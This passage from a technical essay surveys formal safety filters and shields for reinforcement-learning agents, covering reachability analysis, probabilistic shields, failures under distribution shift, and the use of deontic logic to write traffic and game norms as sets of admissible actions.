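
### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts from the states that break the rule and works backwards. At 10 m/s, the car covers 8 m in its first second of full braking, so it will cross the line if it is less than 8 m away. In two seconds it covers 12 m, which rules out every shorter distance. The third second raises the limit to 12.5 m, and further steps do not change it. Repeating this for every speed gives the same set as before without having to guess its formula.

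In the general version, the designer gives each state a margin g(s), which is negative if the state breaks the rule. The computer then solves

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ min_w V(s′) }

where s′ is the next state and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, within known limits. V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. The admissible set consists of the actions that keep V at or above zero for every disturbance within the limits. In continuous time, the equation becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which gives the method its usual name.

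This method gives the largest possible set and a guarantee against every disturbance within the limits, and it works for nonlinear models and sets of any shape. However, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains, the computation grows exponentially with the number of continuous state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for the car's distance and speed, but 10²⁰ points for a drone with ten variables. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables.

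*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor. But a thousandfold speed-up allows only one or two more variables on such a grid. Oh and colleagues point to neural networks that approximate V as a way to handle much larger systems, including walking robots and racing cars, though the guarantee does not automatically hold for an approximation.

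Set-based reachability analysis instead works forwards. It computes a simple shape that contains every state the system could reach, then checks that every state in the shape complies with the rule. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation required usually grows only polynomially with the number of variables. However, the method can represent fewer shapes and may reject safe actions.

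It can be impossible to guarantee safety against everything other people might do. If the model allows another driver to ram the car at any moment, the set of safe states is empty. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers therefore often weaken the requirement to legal or passive safety, which do not count unavoidable violations caused by others. Passive safety may require only that a robot has stopped by the time anything hits it.

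### Shields from temporal logic

Some rules depend on what has already happened. After stopping for a school bus, a car must stay stopped until the lights go off, so its position and speed alone do not determine whether it may move. Linear temporal logic can express these rules with operators like "always" and "until". An algorithm then translates the resulting formula into an automaton, which tracks the relevant history. In this example, the automaton needs one state for "free to drive", one for "waiting for the bus" and one for "rule broken".

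To build the shield, the algorithm pairs every state of the automaton with every state of a finite model of the environment. It deletes the pairs in which the car has broken the rule. It then deletes every pair in which every available action could lead to a deleted pair, and repeats this step until there are no more pairs to delete. In each remaining pair, the shield allows exactly the actions that cannot lead to a deleted pair. This is the same backward calculation as in reachability analysis, applied to a finite set of states.

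Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, formalize this last condition for grid worlds, in which an agent moves between cells. They count any outcome the model includes as possible, however unlikely, so the shield requires only the set of possible outcomes, not their probabilities.

Several admissible actions may remain, and some may be much better for the task than others. Jin and colleagues check whether the agent's current policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If it would not, their shield simulates the outcomes of different actions, with the corrections in place, and uses the results to choose one. In their experiments, even a small N could be enough to find the best path. The choice of N affects only performance, because the shield checks every action before the agent executes it.

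The guarantee covers every sequence of events in the finite model, and the rule can be complicated. But the number of states multiplies with each new feature of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues report that building the automaton takes time exponential in the number of states, and that the computation needed for checks during use grows exponentially with the length of the formula. They conclude that the method suits only small discrete models.

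### Building the set into a network layer

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) combines barrier functions with planning in a method called PS2-RL. The method uses a backup policy, a fixed procedure for getting to safety, to avoid computing the invariant set. A state is in the set if simulating the backup policy from there leads to a small certified region within a fixed time without breaking the rule on the way. For the car, the backup policy would be full braking, and the region would be the states in which the car is stopped behind the line. The simulation then reproduces the condition v²/8 ≤ d without anyone having to derive it.

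One of the two networks the method trains is the backup policy. It receives a reward of βᴺ, with β slightly below 1, for reaching the certified region safely in N steps, and nothing if it fails. Nobody has to verify this network, because failures to reach safety show up in the simulations and only make the set smaller. A conventional controller takes over inside the certified region, and only this part needs a separate proof.

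The second network performs the task and ends in a projection layer. For each point along the simulated backup path, the layer computes how a change in the current action would affect the margin there, which gives a linear constraint on the action. From any state in the set, at least one action satisfies all of these constraints, because the backup policy's action does. Yun and colleagues prove that any network with this layer stays within the rule if it starts in the set, and that the network can still approximate any policy that satisfies the constraints.

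They tested PS2-RL on tasks that reward the agent for following a path that breaks the rule. In one, a simulated vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the lane's centre but was rewarded for following a curve that swung out to 2.5 m. In the other, a drone with ten state variables had to stay below a 3 m ceiling but was rewarded for flying a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above it. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes per trained policy.

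| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Barrier-function filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| High penalty, no constraint | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Low penalty, no constraint | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

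The learned backup policy made a large difference because it could recover from more states. Near the ceiling, it recovered from 69% of the tested states, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one. In a separate test on the lane task with a longer simulation time, the resulting set covered 98% of the largest possible set on the slice that Yun and colleagues examined. The barrier-function filter did poorly on the drone partly because its condition could use only thrust and not rotation.

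The high-penalty policy never left the lane either, so test results alone do not distinguish it from PS2-RL there. Only PS2-RL has a proof, which does not depend on how training went. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the trained drone policy, none of its episodes were safe. Adding the layer to a policy trained without it made every episode safe, but the tracking errors were 41–45% larger.

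PS2-RL also scales much better than a grid. The computation needed to simulate the backup path grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables. The drone's network took 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a single graphics processor. Limiting the drone by two walls as well as the ceiling nearly tripled the number of constraints, from 110 to 312, but raised the time per decision by only about a third.

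The proof requires a known, deterministic model, and Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on hardware. In their simulated experiments, the layer had the correct model of the environment. The perfect safety record therefore mainly confirms that the implementation matches the theorem, and it is weak evidence of how a real drone would perform in wind.

### When no action is certain to be safe

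For an agent like the delivery drone among erratic aircraft, the designer may have to settle for a probabilistic guarantee. Such a guarantee can also be useful when a completely safe action exists, because a shield that blocks every slightly risky action may block nearly every useful one. But enforcing a limit on the overall probability of failure with a shield is surprisingly hard.

A common approach, called a δ-shield, blocks an action if its risk is too far above that of the safest available action. The trouble is that small risks add up. If each decision adds a 1% chance of a crash, an agent that makes 100 such decisions crashes with a probability of about 63%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that δ-shields therefore do not guarantee any overall limit. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability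 of each outcome of each action.)

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can stop every agent that would exceed a limit on overall risk without also restricting some agents that would meet it. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to room A or room B. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the overall risk of death must not exceed 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one room, whichever it is, meets the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to die.

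Suppose the agent arrives in A and proposes the fatal action. The shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in B. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, it lets the third agent die. If it blocks the action in A, it interferes with the first agent, whose policy was within the limit. A shield therefore cannot both enforce the limit on every policy and leave every compliant policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues show that this conflict can arise for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. With a limit of exactly zero, a classical shield does both.

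The designer has to choose between giving the agent more freedom and guaranteeing that the limit is kept. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that did not occur. It never interferes with a compliant policy, but it can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those situations. It enforces the limit, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield.

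A saturated shield is a compromise that enforces the limit but would break it by allowing any further policy. In the example, it could allow the fatal action in A and always block it in B. Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes such a shield directly, so they approach one step by step. They start with a classical shield and permit an action it blocked, in the situation where it came up, if even the worst policy the enlarged shield allows would stay within the limit. The shield can learn this way while in use, but it may change only between episodes, because the guarantee fails if it changes during one.

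One test used a simulated delivery drone that had a 24% probability of crashing under a policy that ignored safety. With a risk limit of 20%, the classical shield eliminated the risk but allowed only 21% of the proposed actions. The δ-shield allowed all of them and left the risk at 24%. The shield that learned during use allowed 54% and had a risk of 16%. In a power-management task with a risk limit of 1%, the δ-shield again allowed every action and left the probability of failure at 48%, whereas the shield that learned during use reduced it to 1%.

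The δ-shield can still be the better choice for a cautious policy. One drone policy had a risk of only 1.4% without a shield. With the risk limit set at 20%, the δ-shield correctly did not intervene, while the new shield blocked about a fifth of the policy's actions for no benefit.

The new shields also require more knowledge than a classical shield. Heck and colleagues assume a complete and correct model, including the probability of every outcome. The largest model in their tests had about 87,000 states.

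## What the guarantee is worth under distribution shift

All the methods in the last section compute the admissible set from a model of how the world behaves and measurements of its current state. Premise 3 is that both the model and the measurements are correct in deployment. A distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions of design or training and those of use, can make premise 3 false while premise 1 remains true. A constraint layer with an exact formula still returns an output in the set it was given, however unusual the input, but this does not show that the set is correct.

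### The car on a wet road

Suppose it has rained, and the car's brakes now deliver 2.5 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². The filter still uses the stopping distance for a dry road, v²/8. At 25 m from the line and 10 m/s, it reduces a proposed acceleration of +2 m/s² to +0.81 m/s², as before, and commands full braking a second later, with 14.6 m left. On the wet road the car needs 23.4 m to stop, so it comes to rest about 8.8 m past the line.

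The software worked as designed. It made both corrections on time, and both commands were admissible in its model. With the right stopping distance, v²/5, the condition for the first second would have been

(10 + a)²/5 ≤ 15 − a/2,

which gives a limit of about −1.17. The car should have been braking at 1.17 m/s² or more when the filter let it speed up.

The filter's measurements reveal the error only when it is too late to stop before the line. After one second of braking, the car is 5.0 m from the line and moving at 8.3 m/s, instead of the 6.8 m/s the model predicted. Even the dry-road formula now requires 8.6 m to stop, so no action is admissible. An ideal filter is especially vulnerable to this kind of error because it lets the network take the car to the edge of the computed set, which leaves no margin for model error.

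### Which model errors are harmless

If the brakes were better than the model assumed, the car would stop early. Errors in a shield's model can likewise be harmless in one direction, because the model only has to list the possible outcomes of each action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) prove theorems about which errors in such a model leave the shield valid.

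For a rule of the form "never enter a bad state", the shield stays valid if the model's list includes every outcome that can really occur, because each allowed action keeps the agent among the safe states under every outcome on the list. If even one real outcome is missing, the guarantee no longer holds. The probabilities, however, can be wrong by any amount. If the model gives a 10% chance that a gust pushes the delivery drone sideways and the real chance is 60%, the shield still works. Including outcomes that never happen only makes the shield stricter.

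If the agent must reach a goal as well as stay safe, the model must also exclude outcomes that cannot happen in reality. Suppose that in the model, attempts to cross a windy gap sometimes succeed, so a drone that keeps trying will eventually get across. If no attempt can succeed in reality, the drone stays safe but never gets across.

The wet road is a missing outcome, because the model had no entry for brakes that deliver 2.5 m/s². An engineer could add it by assuming that the brakes deliver anything between 2.5 and 4 m/s² and computing the set for the worst case, as reachability analysis does with disturbances. The acceleration limit at 25 m is then −1.17 m/s² on every road, which is safe in the rain but makes the car brake on dry roads where it could have accelerated. The guarantee still holds only if the brakes stay within the assumed range. On snow that allows only 2 m/s², the more cautious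 filter would let the car stop 3.9 m past the line, compared with 14.6 m for the original filter.

### Wrong observations

Even with a correct model, the filter can have the wrong state. If the engineers know that the distance sensor is never off by more than 1 m, they can subtract 1 m from every reading. At a reading of 25 m, this lowers the limit on a dry road from +0.81 to +0.49, a small reduction. Errors in the signal's colour are harder to handle because a margin on the distance doesn't help. If the camera classifies a red signal as green, the filter has no line to enforce, and every acceleration from −4 to +2 is admissible.

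Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studies a filter that depends on such a classification from moment to moment. A simulated car meets a person crossing the road, who is modeled as moving at up to 2 m/s on foot or up to 8 m/s on a Segway. A filter that always accounts for both cases can restrict the car more than necessary, so this one uses the car's running estimate of which case applies. When the estimated probability of a case drops below a threshold, set at 0.2 in the example, the filter stops accounting for the movements possible in that case.

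The filter works well as long as the car's estimate of the person's type is right. If the car wrongly rules out the Segway, the filter leaves room for only 2 m of movement in the next second, when the person could move 8 m. The estimate can also be hard to get right when it matters. In one simulation, an adversary trained to cause collisions controlled the person and found movements that kept the car's estimate near fifty-fifty, which made it difficult to identify the type in time.

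### Learned filters and unfamiliar objects

Some failures, such as spilling sweets from a soft plastic bag, are easy to recognise but very hard to describe with equations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore built a filter from learned parts. A world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier recognises latent states in which something has spilled. A third network approximates V, the reachability function from the last section, using the world model in place of equations of motion and the classifier in place of the margin g.

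The task was to handle an open bag of Skittles with a robot arm without spilling any. The filter was trained on 1,300 recorded runs: 1,000 of random movements, 150 in which the robot picked up the bag cleanly and 150 in which it spilled. Nakamura and colleagues then tested a flawed policy, trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, in 15 runs without the filter and 15 with it. The policy spilled in 11 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter greatly reduced spills but did not guarantee against them, even with the bag it had been trained on.

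To test the filter under a shift, they replayed a recorded motion known to cause a spill and changed the bag or the background. All the training had used a red bag on a wooden table. The filter prevented spills from a green bag, a purple bag, and the red bag on a black cloth. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. With the Classic bag, it began to override the motion before the sweets fell out, but too late to prevent the spill.

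The M&M's bags were stiffer and more papery than the Skittles bags, and their contents differed in weight. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image-processing part of the system, pre-trained on a large collection of pictures, matched the new bags to the old ones, while the part that predicts motion could not be expected to work on a bag that moves differently. If so, the system faced the worst combination, an object that looks familiar but moves in an unfamiliar way. The tests replayed only one motion, so they show that the filter can fail on such objects but not how often.

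Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. In a driving simulation, Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data without any right turns. The resulting filter classified states as hopeless if the only escape was to the right, which is overcautious but safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a more dangerous case in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained a world model on data in which the vehicle never entered one of two forbidden zones. When the model predicted the result of driving into that zone, its images showed the vehicle jumping to a safe place elsewhere, so a filter based on those predictions would let the vehicle drive in.

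To address this, they treat unfamiliarity itself as a failure. They train several small networks, five in the robot tasks, to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree except where there was little training data. If their disagreement about a predicted step exceeds a threshold, the filter counts that step as a failure, just like a spill, and the computation of V then steers the robot away from states that lead there.

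Seo and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top block falling off the bottom one. They ran each method from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent filter with uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

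The new filter halved the failures of the unfiltered policy, but one run in five still failed. It also corrected about five times as many steps as the old filter and sometimes kept the arm from finishing.

They also made the robot stop and request human help if even the fallback action leads to a step on which the networks' predictions disagree too much. On a real arm playing Jenga, the system continued to work when a block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training data. Seo and colleagues did not try it on bags of sweets. That test would be informative because the bags may look similar enough to the training data that the robot would not halt.

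### A four-legged robot on unseen maps

A filter with explicit equations can also fail under a shift. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a policy to steer a four-legged robot around obstacles with a filter in place. Ten times a second, the filter takes distance readings in 120 directions and calculates whether the robot could still stop without hitting anything. It checks 20 moments over the next four seconds, which makes 2,400 conditions. It merges these and a few others into one, so that an exact formula can correct the command.

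Cinun and Hu prove that the robot in their model never hits an obstacle and always has a safe way to stop. They trained the policy on five simulated maps and tested it on three new ones. The first kept the obstacles in rows but added more of them, the second had narrower passages, and the third had obstacles of new shapes and sizes with even narrower gaps. They counted a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall as a failure.

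| Maps | Filter | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maps | Off | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| Training maps | On | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| New, small change | On | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| New, medium change | On | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| New, large change | On | 61.4% | 38.6% |

These are good results by the standards of the field. On the map with the largest change, a policy trained and run without a filter succeeded only 17.4% of the time. The real robot reached its goal in 22 of 30 trials on one course and 23 of 30 on another. But a failure rate of 38.6% is far from what the theorem guarantees. The comparison with the filter off covers only the training maps, so it is also unclear how much of the success on the new maps came from the filter and how much from what the network had learned.

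Another experiment by Cinun and Hu shows more directly that the guarantee did not carry over. They trained four versions of the policy behind the same filter, changing only how the training algorithm accounted for the filter's corrections. On the hardest map, the four versions failed in 20.6%, 38.6%, 93.8% and 98.0% of runs. If the guarantee had held there, none of them would have hit anything, whatever the network proposed, but safety depended heavily on the network.

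The theorem covers a simplified robot under continuous control, but the actual filter updates ten times a second, and at its top speed of 2 m/s the robot moves 20 cm between updates. The filter checks the planned stop only at points 0.2 seconds apart. It accounts only for obstacles in the current distance readings, so it ignores any that are hidden behind others. It also assumes that the robot slows almost as soon as the commanded speed drops. In the model, a robot moving at 2 m/s stops within 25 cm, an assumption that plays the same role as the car's 4 m/s². Tight gaps leave less room for all of these errors. The failure rates combine collisions with falls, so we cannot tell from them which assumption mattered most.

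### When no action is admissible

A wrong model can lead the system into a state where no action is admissible, as happened to the car after a second of braking. A sudden event, such as a child running into the road, can do the same even when the model is otherwise right. The guarantee no longer applies in such a state, and what the system does next depends on a choice the designer made separately.

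A formula can return a command that can't be carried out, such as HardNet's braking of 5.1 m/s² for brakes that deliver 4. SAFTER's formula has a similar gap, because there can be states in which its condition fails and no command immediately affects that condition. A fixed fallback, like full braking, at least gives the car an action it can carry out. Another option is to take the least bad action available, as Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) do in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. Their shield samples several actions from the policy and gives each a safety score. If no score is positive, it executes the highest-scoring action.

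The halting rule of Seo and colleagues makes sense for a robot arm on a table, where standing still is nearly always safe. A drone cannot halt in mid-air without working motors and an estimate of its position, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. Designers therefore need a fallback that remains safe when the model is wrong, and designing one can be as hard as solving the original problem.

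### Learning the model from samples

When a rule limits the probability of failure, the shield needs accurate probabilities as well as a list of possible outcomes. Engineers usually have to estimate these probabilities from data. If an action led to a crash in 2 of 100 trials, the best estimate is 2%, but the true figure could easily be 1% or 4%. A shield that relies on the estimate can exceed its limit because the sample happened to include unusually few crashes.

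In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute the shield for the worst case in a set of probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the permitted probability of failure. At each step, it must divide the remaining budget among the possible next states so that the worst-case average of the new budgets does not exceed the old one.

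For example, suppose the remaining budget is 5%, and the agent's next action either causes a crash or lets it continue to a new state. If the risk of a crash is known to be exactly 2%, the agent can take a budget of about 3.1% into the next state, because 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031 is about 0.05. If the risk is known only to lie between 1% and 3%, the shield uses 3%, and the budget falls to about 2.1%.

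The budgets also avoid the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, which applies to shields that evaluate an agent by the actions it proposes. In their two-room example with the 50% limit, an agent that would take the fatal action only in A assigns a budget of 100% to A and 0% to B before the coin toss, an average of 50%. An agent that would take it in both rooms cannot assign 100% to each, because the average would exceed the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for the worst case in the set, their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. In their experiments, shields built from single estimates could exceed the limit, while theirs stayed within it and lost less reward as the number of samples grew.

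The guarantee involves a permitted risk of failure, such as 5%, and a level of confidence, such as 99%, that the samples were representative enough for the set to contain the true value. Neither probability covers a change in the environment after sampling. If all the braking data come from dry roads, more data will narrow the range around the dry-road value, and the shield will exclude the wet-road value with increasing statistical confidence.

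### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a popular way to attach a guarantee to a learned model without assuming much about it. An engineer measures the model's errors on fresh data. If there are 99 errors, sorted from smallest to largest, the next error will be no larger than the 95th with a probability of at least 95%. The only assumption is that the errors, including the new one, are exchangeable, so the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The model can be a neural network of any size and quality, but a poor model has large errors and so gets a wide margin.

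A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the 99 measurements are stopping distances on dry roads, a stop on a wet road will almost certainly be the longest, rather than being equally likely to take any rank.

Hu uses a related method, developed by Lin and Bansal, to certify a learned filter as a whole. The engineer draws starting states at random from the set that the filter treats as safe, simulates the system from each one and counts the failures. If there are no failures in 299 runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is at most 1%, since a system that failed more often would complete 299 runs without failing less than 5% of the time. If there is one failure, the same conclusion requires 473 runs.

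The 1% is an average over starting states drawn in the same way as the sampled ones, so the system could still fail every time from a small region that makes up 1% of the set. If deployment puts the system in that region more often than the sampling did, the real failure rate will be higher. The runs also have a fixed length and depend on the simulator's model of other people's behaviour.

When too many runs fail, the standard remedy is to shrink the safe set everywhere until the remaining failures are rare enough. Hu points out that this shrinks the whole set because of failures that occur where the car misjudges the other person. Hu proposes certifying and using the filter only where the car's estimate is likely to be reliable. In simulated driving against a deceptive opponent, this produced a substantially larger certified set.

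Seo and colleagues use a conformal guarantee to choose the threshold for disagreement among their networks. The guarantee limits how often the filter raises a false alarm on data like the training data, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar situation, because they had no labelled examples of such situations to calibrate on. They add that the model can also be wrong in familiar situations, and they do not claim that the complete filter is certain to prevent failures.

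### Updating the model during use

A filter can also try to adapt as conditions change. The shield of Kwon and colleagues predicts the next state with a weighted sum of functions learned in advance. The functions stay fixed, but the shield recalculates the weights from recent experience, so its predictions adjust to the actual friction or mass without retraining. It subtracts a safety margin from the predicted clearance to obstacles, once for the error in the robot's position and once for the error in the obstacle's. Adaptive conformal prediction sets the margin, widening it when recent predictions have been poor and narrowing it when they have been good.

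Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with hidden changes in gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia. The values ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, but were either 0.15–0.3 or 1.7–2.5 in the tests, which also had more obstacles. Combined with a training term that discourages risky actions, the shield came close to the best available balance of reward and violations on all four tasks, even though the competing methods received the true hidden values as an input. Some competitors had few violations but earned much less reward. Violations still occurred with the shield, and Kwon and colleagues have not tested the method on a physical robot.

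Adapting takes time and informative data. In these tests, the hidden values stayed fixed within an episode, and the shield spent the first 100 steps collecting data before it applied the conformal margin. The car at the red light has no time to collect data first. It would also learn little from ordinary driving, because braking at 1 m/s² works equally well on dry and wet roads, and the difference would appear only when braking harder than 2.5 m/s².

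Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin and ε̄, a number between 0 and 1, accounts for the steps at which the shield has no safe action to choose. They set a target of 2% for δ. If there is always a safe action, ε̄ is zero and the bound is 2%. If ε̄ is 0.1, the bound rises to 11.8%, and if it is 1, the bound is 100%, which every agent satisfies. They note that guaranteeing an ε̄ of zero would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

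## Whether a norm can be written as a set of admissible actions

If the filter, the brakes and the sensors all work, and the car never crosses the stop line while the signal is red, it has followed the formal rule. Premise 4 adds that following the formal rule amounts to following the norm. This is true almost by definition for some norms, but for others it is hard to see what set of admissible actions would make it true.

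### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic is the logic of what an agent must, may or must not do. O(p) means "p is obligatory", P(p) means "p is permitted" and F(p) means "p is forbidden". In the standard version, O can define the other two, since F(p) is equivalent to O(not p), and P(p) holds when O(not p) does not. The stop-line rule is that F(cross) holds when the signal is red.

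O(p), read as "it ought to be the case that p", can be true while p is false. For example, drivers ought to stop at red lights but sometimes don't. Jones and Sergot (1995), in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, use the library regulations at Imperial College to argue that deontic logic is needed as soon as someone has to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, write that a main difference between norms and other constraints is that norms typically allow for violation.

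A hard constraint removes the possibility of violating the norm. As long as the constraint works, "the car must not cross" and "the car does not cross" always have the same truth value, so deontic logic adds nothing. Deontic logic matters when the car crosses although it must not, or when several norms apply at once.

### Preventing violations or punishing them

Researchers who study normative multi-agent systems (groups of agents under explicit norms) call the hard-constraint approach regimentation. The alternative is enforcement, which leaves the forbidden action possible but attaches a sanction to it. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit the distinction to Jones and Sergot. In their example, a bank's software can prevent an account from being overdrawn, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance.

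Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal definition. They model the system as a set of states with transitions between them, and write a norm as

pre → [a]viol,

which means that wherever the condition pre holds, action a leads to a violation. Regimentation deletes all of these transitions from the model. For the car, this is the same as removing actions from the admissible set A(s). Enforcement keeps the transitions and adds a punishment that makes them a bad choice for a rational agent. A penalty in training works in much the same way.

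Grossi and colleagues report the usual arguments for regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation makes a system more predictable and suits agents who make mistakes. But it makes the system less flexible, and the people who write the rules also make mistakes, because they can't foresee every circumstance. Enforcement lets an agent break a rule when the rule makes no sense in its situation. For this reason, they think most people prefer enforcement, provided that the legal system is reliable. But if punishments are very severe, an agent that has already broken the norm has little reason to avoid breaking it again.

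Removing actions cannot guarantee compliance with some norms. Grossi and colleagues give the example of the duty to return a library book within two weeks. The library cannot make a borrower return the book by deleting actions from its own computer system.

They also describe a compromise, which undoes an action if its result is a violation. If the norm forbids throwing a six, ordinary regimentation has to ban throwing the die, whereas the compromise allows the throw and undoes it if it comes up six. This works for a database update but not for a car that has already entered a junction, because the entry can't be undone.

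Noriega and colleagues raise a more philosophical objection, that a constraint an agent cannot violate looks less like a norm and more like a law of physics. I don't think this matters much for a robotaxi. Its passengers and other road users care about whether it stops, and its designers, unlike a library, control every output. Noriega and colleagues themselves argue that when an agent represents a person, the regulations apply to the person. A company can therefore make it impossible for its cars to violate a rule and still face sanctions itself, as Waymo did when its cars received citations. The argument about foresight is the one that carries over to AI systems, since whoever writes the admissible set has to anticipate the cases in which the rule should not be followed.

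### What the stop-line rule leaves out

Suppose the local traffic code lets a driver edge over the stop line on red to make way for an ambulance. A car whose filter enforces only the stop-line rule can't move, so it blocks the ambulance. The admissible set can depend on the state, so the designer can fix this by including in the state whether an ambulance is waiting and allowing the car to cross the line when one is. But every exception adds something the sensors have to recognise, which makes premise 3 harder to satisfy.

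Exceptions also increase the number of rules needed. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a rule that a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A human driver understands this at once, but a machine must also be told that turning right counts as proceeding, since otherwise the permission would not be an exception to the prohibition. It also needs a definition of "safe", which might count moving within 1 m of another object as unsafe.

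Duties that arise only after a violation, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, are harder to write as a set of admissible actions. For example, a driver who has crossed the line on red by mistake should clear the junction rather than stop in it. On the wet road of the previous section, the car braked fully and stopped 8.8 m past the line. By then, no action was admissible under the stop-line rule, and full braking may have been the worst thing to do.

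If the designer wrote this duty as another exception, allowing the car to be over the line on red if it is clearing the junction, a car that drove straight through the red light without slowing down would satisfy the rule. Hatschka and colleagues make the same point with a standard puzzle about a holiday cottage, which has two rules: there must be no fence, and if there is a fence, it must be white. An owner who puts up a white fence has still broken the first rule, so reading the second as "white fences are allowed" loses part of the first.

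Norms can also conflict. Waymo's software had to stay stopped for a school bus and also keep out of the bus's way. If each duty were a hard constraint, a car that judged itself to be in the way would have no admissible action, because one duty would allow only staying still and the other only moving. Standard deontic logic can't handle such conflicts either, because in it two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory. The usual solution is to rank the norms. In an example from Hatschka and colleagues, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. They rank the duty to the child higher. Waymo also responded by changing priorities.

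The designer must also turn open terms such as "reasonable care" into numbers. The 1 m rule allows a car to pass 1.1 m from a toddler at full speed, but forbids it to creep past a wall 0.9 m away. Adding conditions can fix both cases, but Neufeld doubts that anyone can always list every situation that counts as a violation. Courts decide case by case, often after something has gone wrong, rather than trying to list every violation in advance. A filter has to accept or reject an action before the car moves.

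### How the normative supervisor works

One response is to keep the norms as rules and recompute the set of admissible actions at every step. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) presents such a system, and a longer paper, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), tests it more fully. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, in which further information can overturn a conclusion.

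The red-light example shows the three types of rule in this logic. A strict rule, such as the rule that turning right counts as proceeding, always holds. A defeasible rule, such as the ban on proceeding on red, normally holds. A defeater only blocks a conclusion. In this example, it stops the ban from applying to a right turn that is safe. The theorem prover SPINdle accepts a conclusion if an applicable rule supports it and every opposing rule either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger one.

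Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for extra points. They added a norm against eating ghosts and called the result vegan Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3 of the maze, and an edible ghost is two cells to the north, in row 5. The supervisor then does the following:

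1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is edible, and the list of possible moves. It translates the positions and the ghosts' condition into logical facts.
2. It adds the norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, along with rules that connect "eating" to moves in the maze. One rule states that a ghost in row 5 is within range of the cell to the north. Another states that if an edible ghost is within range to the north and Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, then Pac-Man must not move north.
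3. The facts, the rules and a ranking of the rules form a defeasible theory. SPINdle derives its conclusions, which here include a ban on moving north.
4. The supervisor deletes every forbidden move from the list, and the policy picks the best of the remaining moves.

The supervisor masks actions, using the theorem prover SPINdle to compute the mask. The rules are conservative, since they forbid the move north even though the ghost may go elsewhere. The theory rarely had more than 50 rules, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average. The policy was a weighted sum of features, not a neural network, but the supervisor doesn't use the policy's internals, so it could filter a network's moves in the same way.

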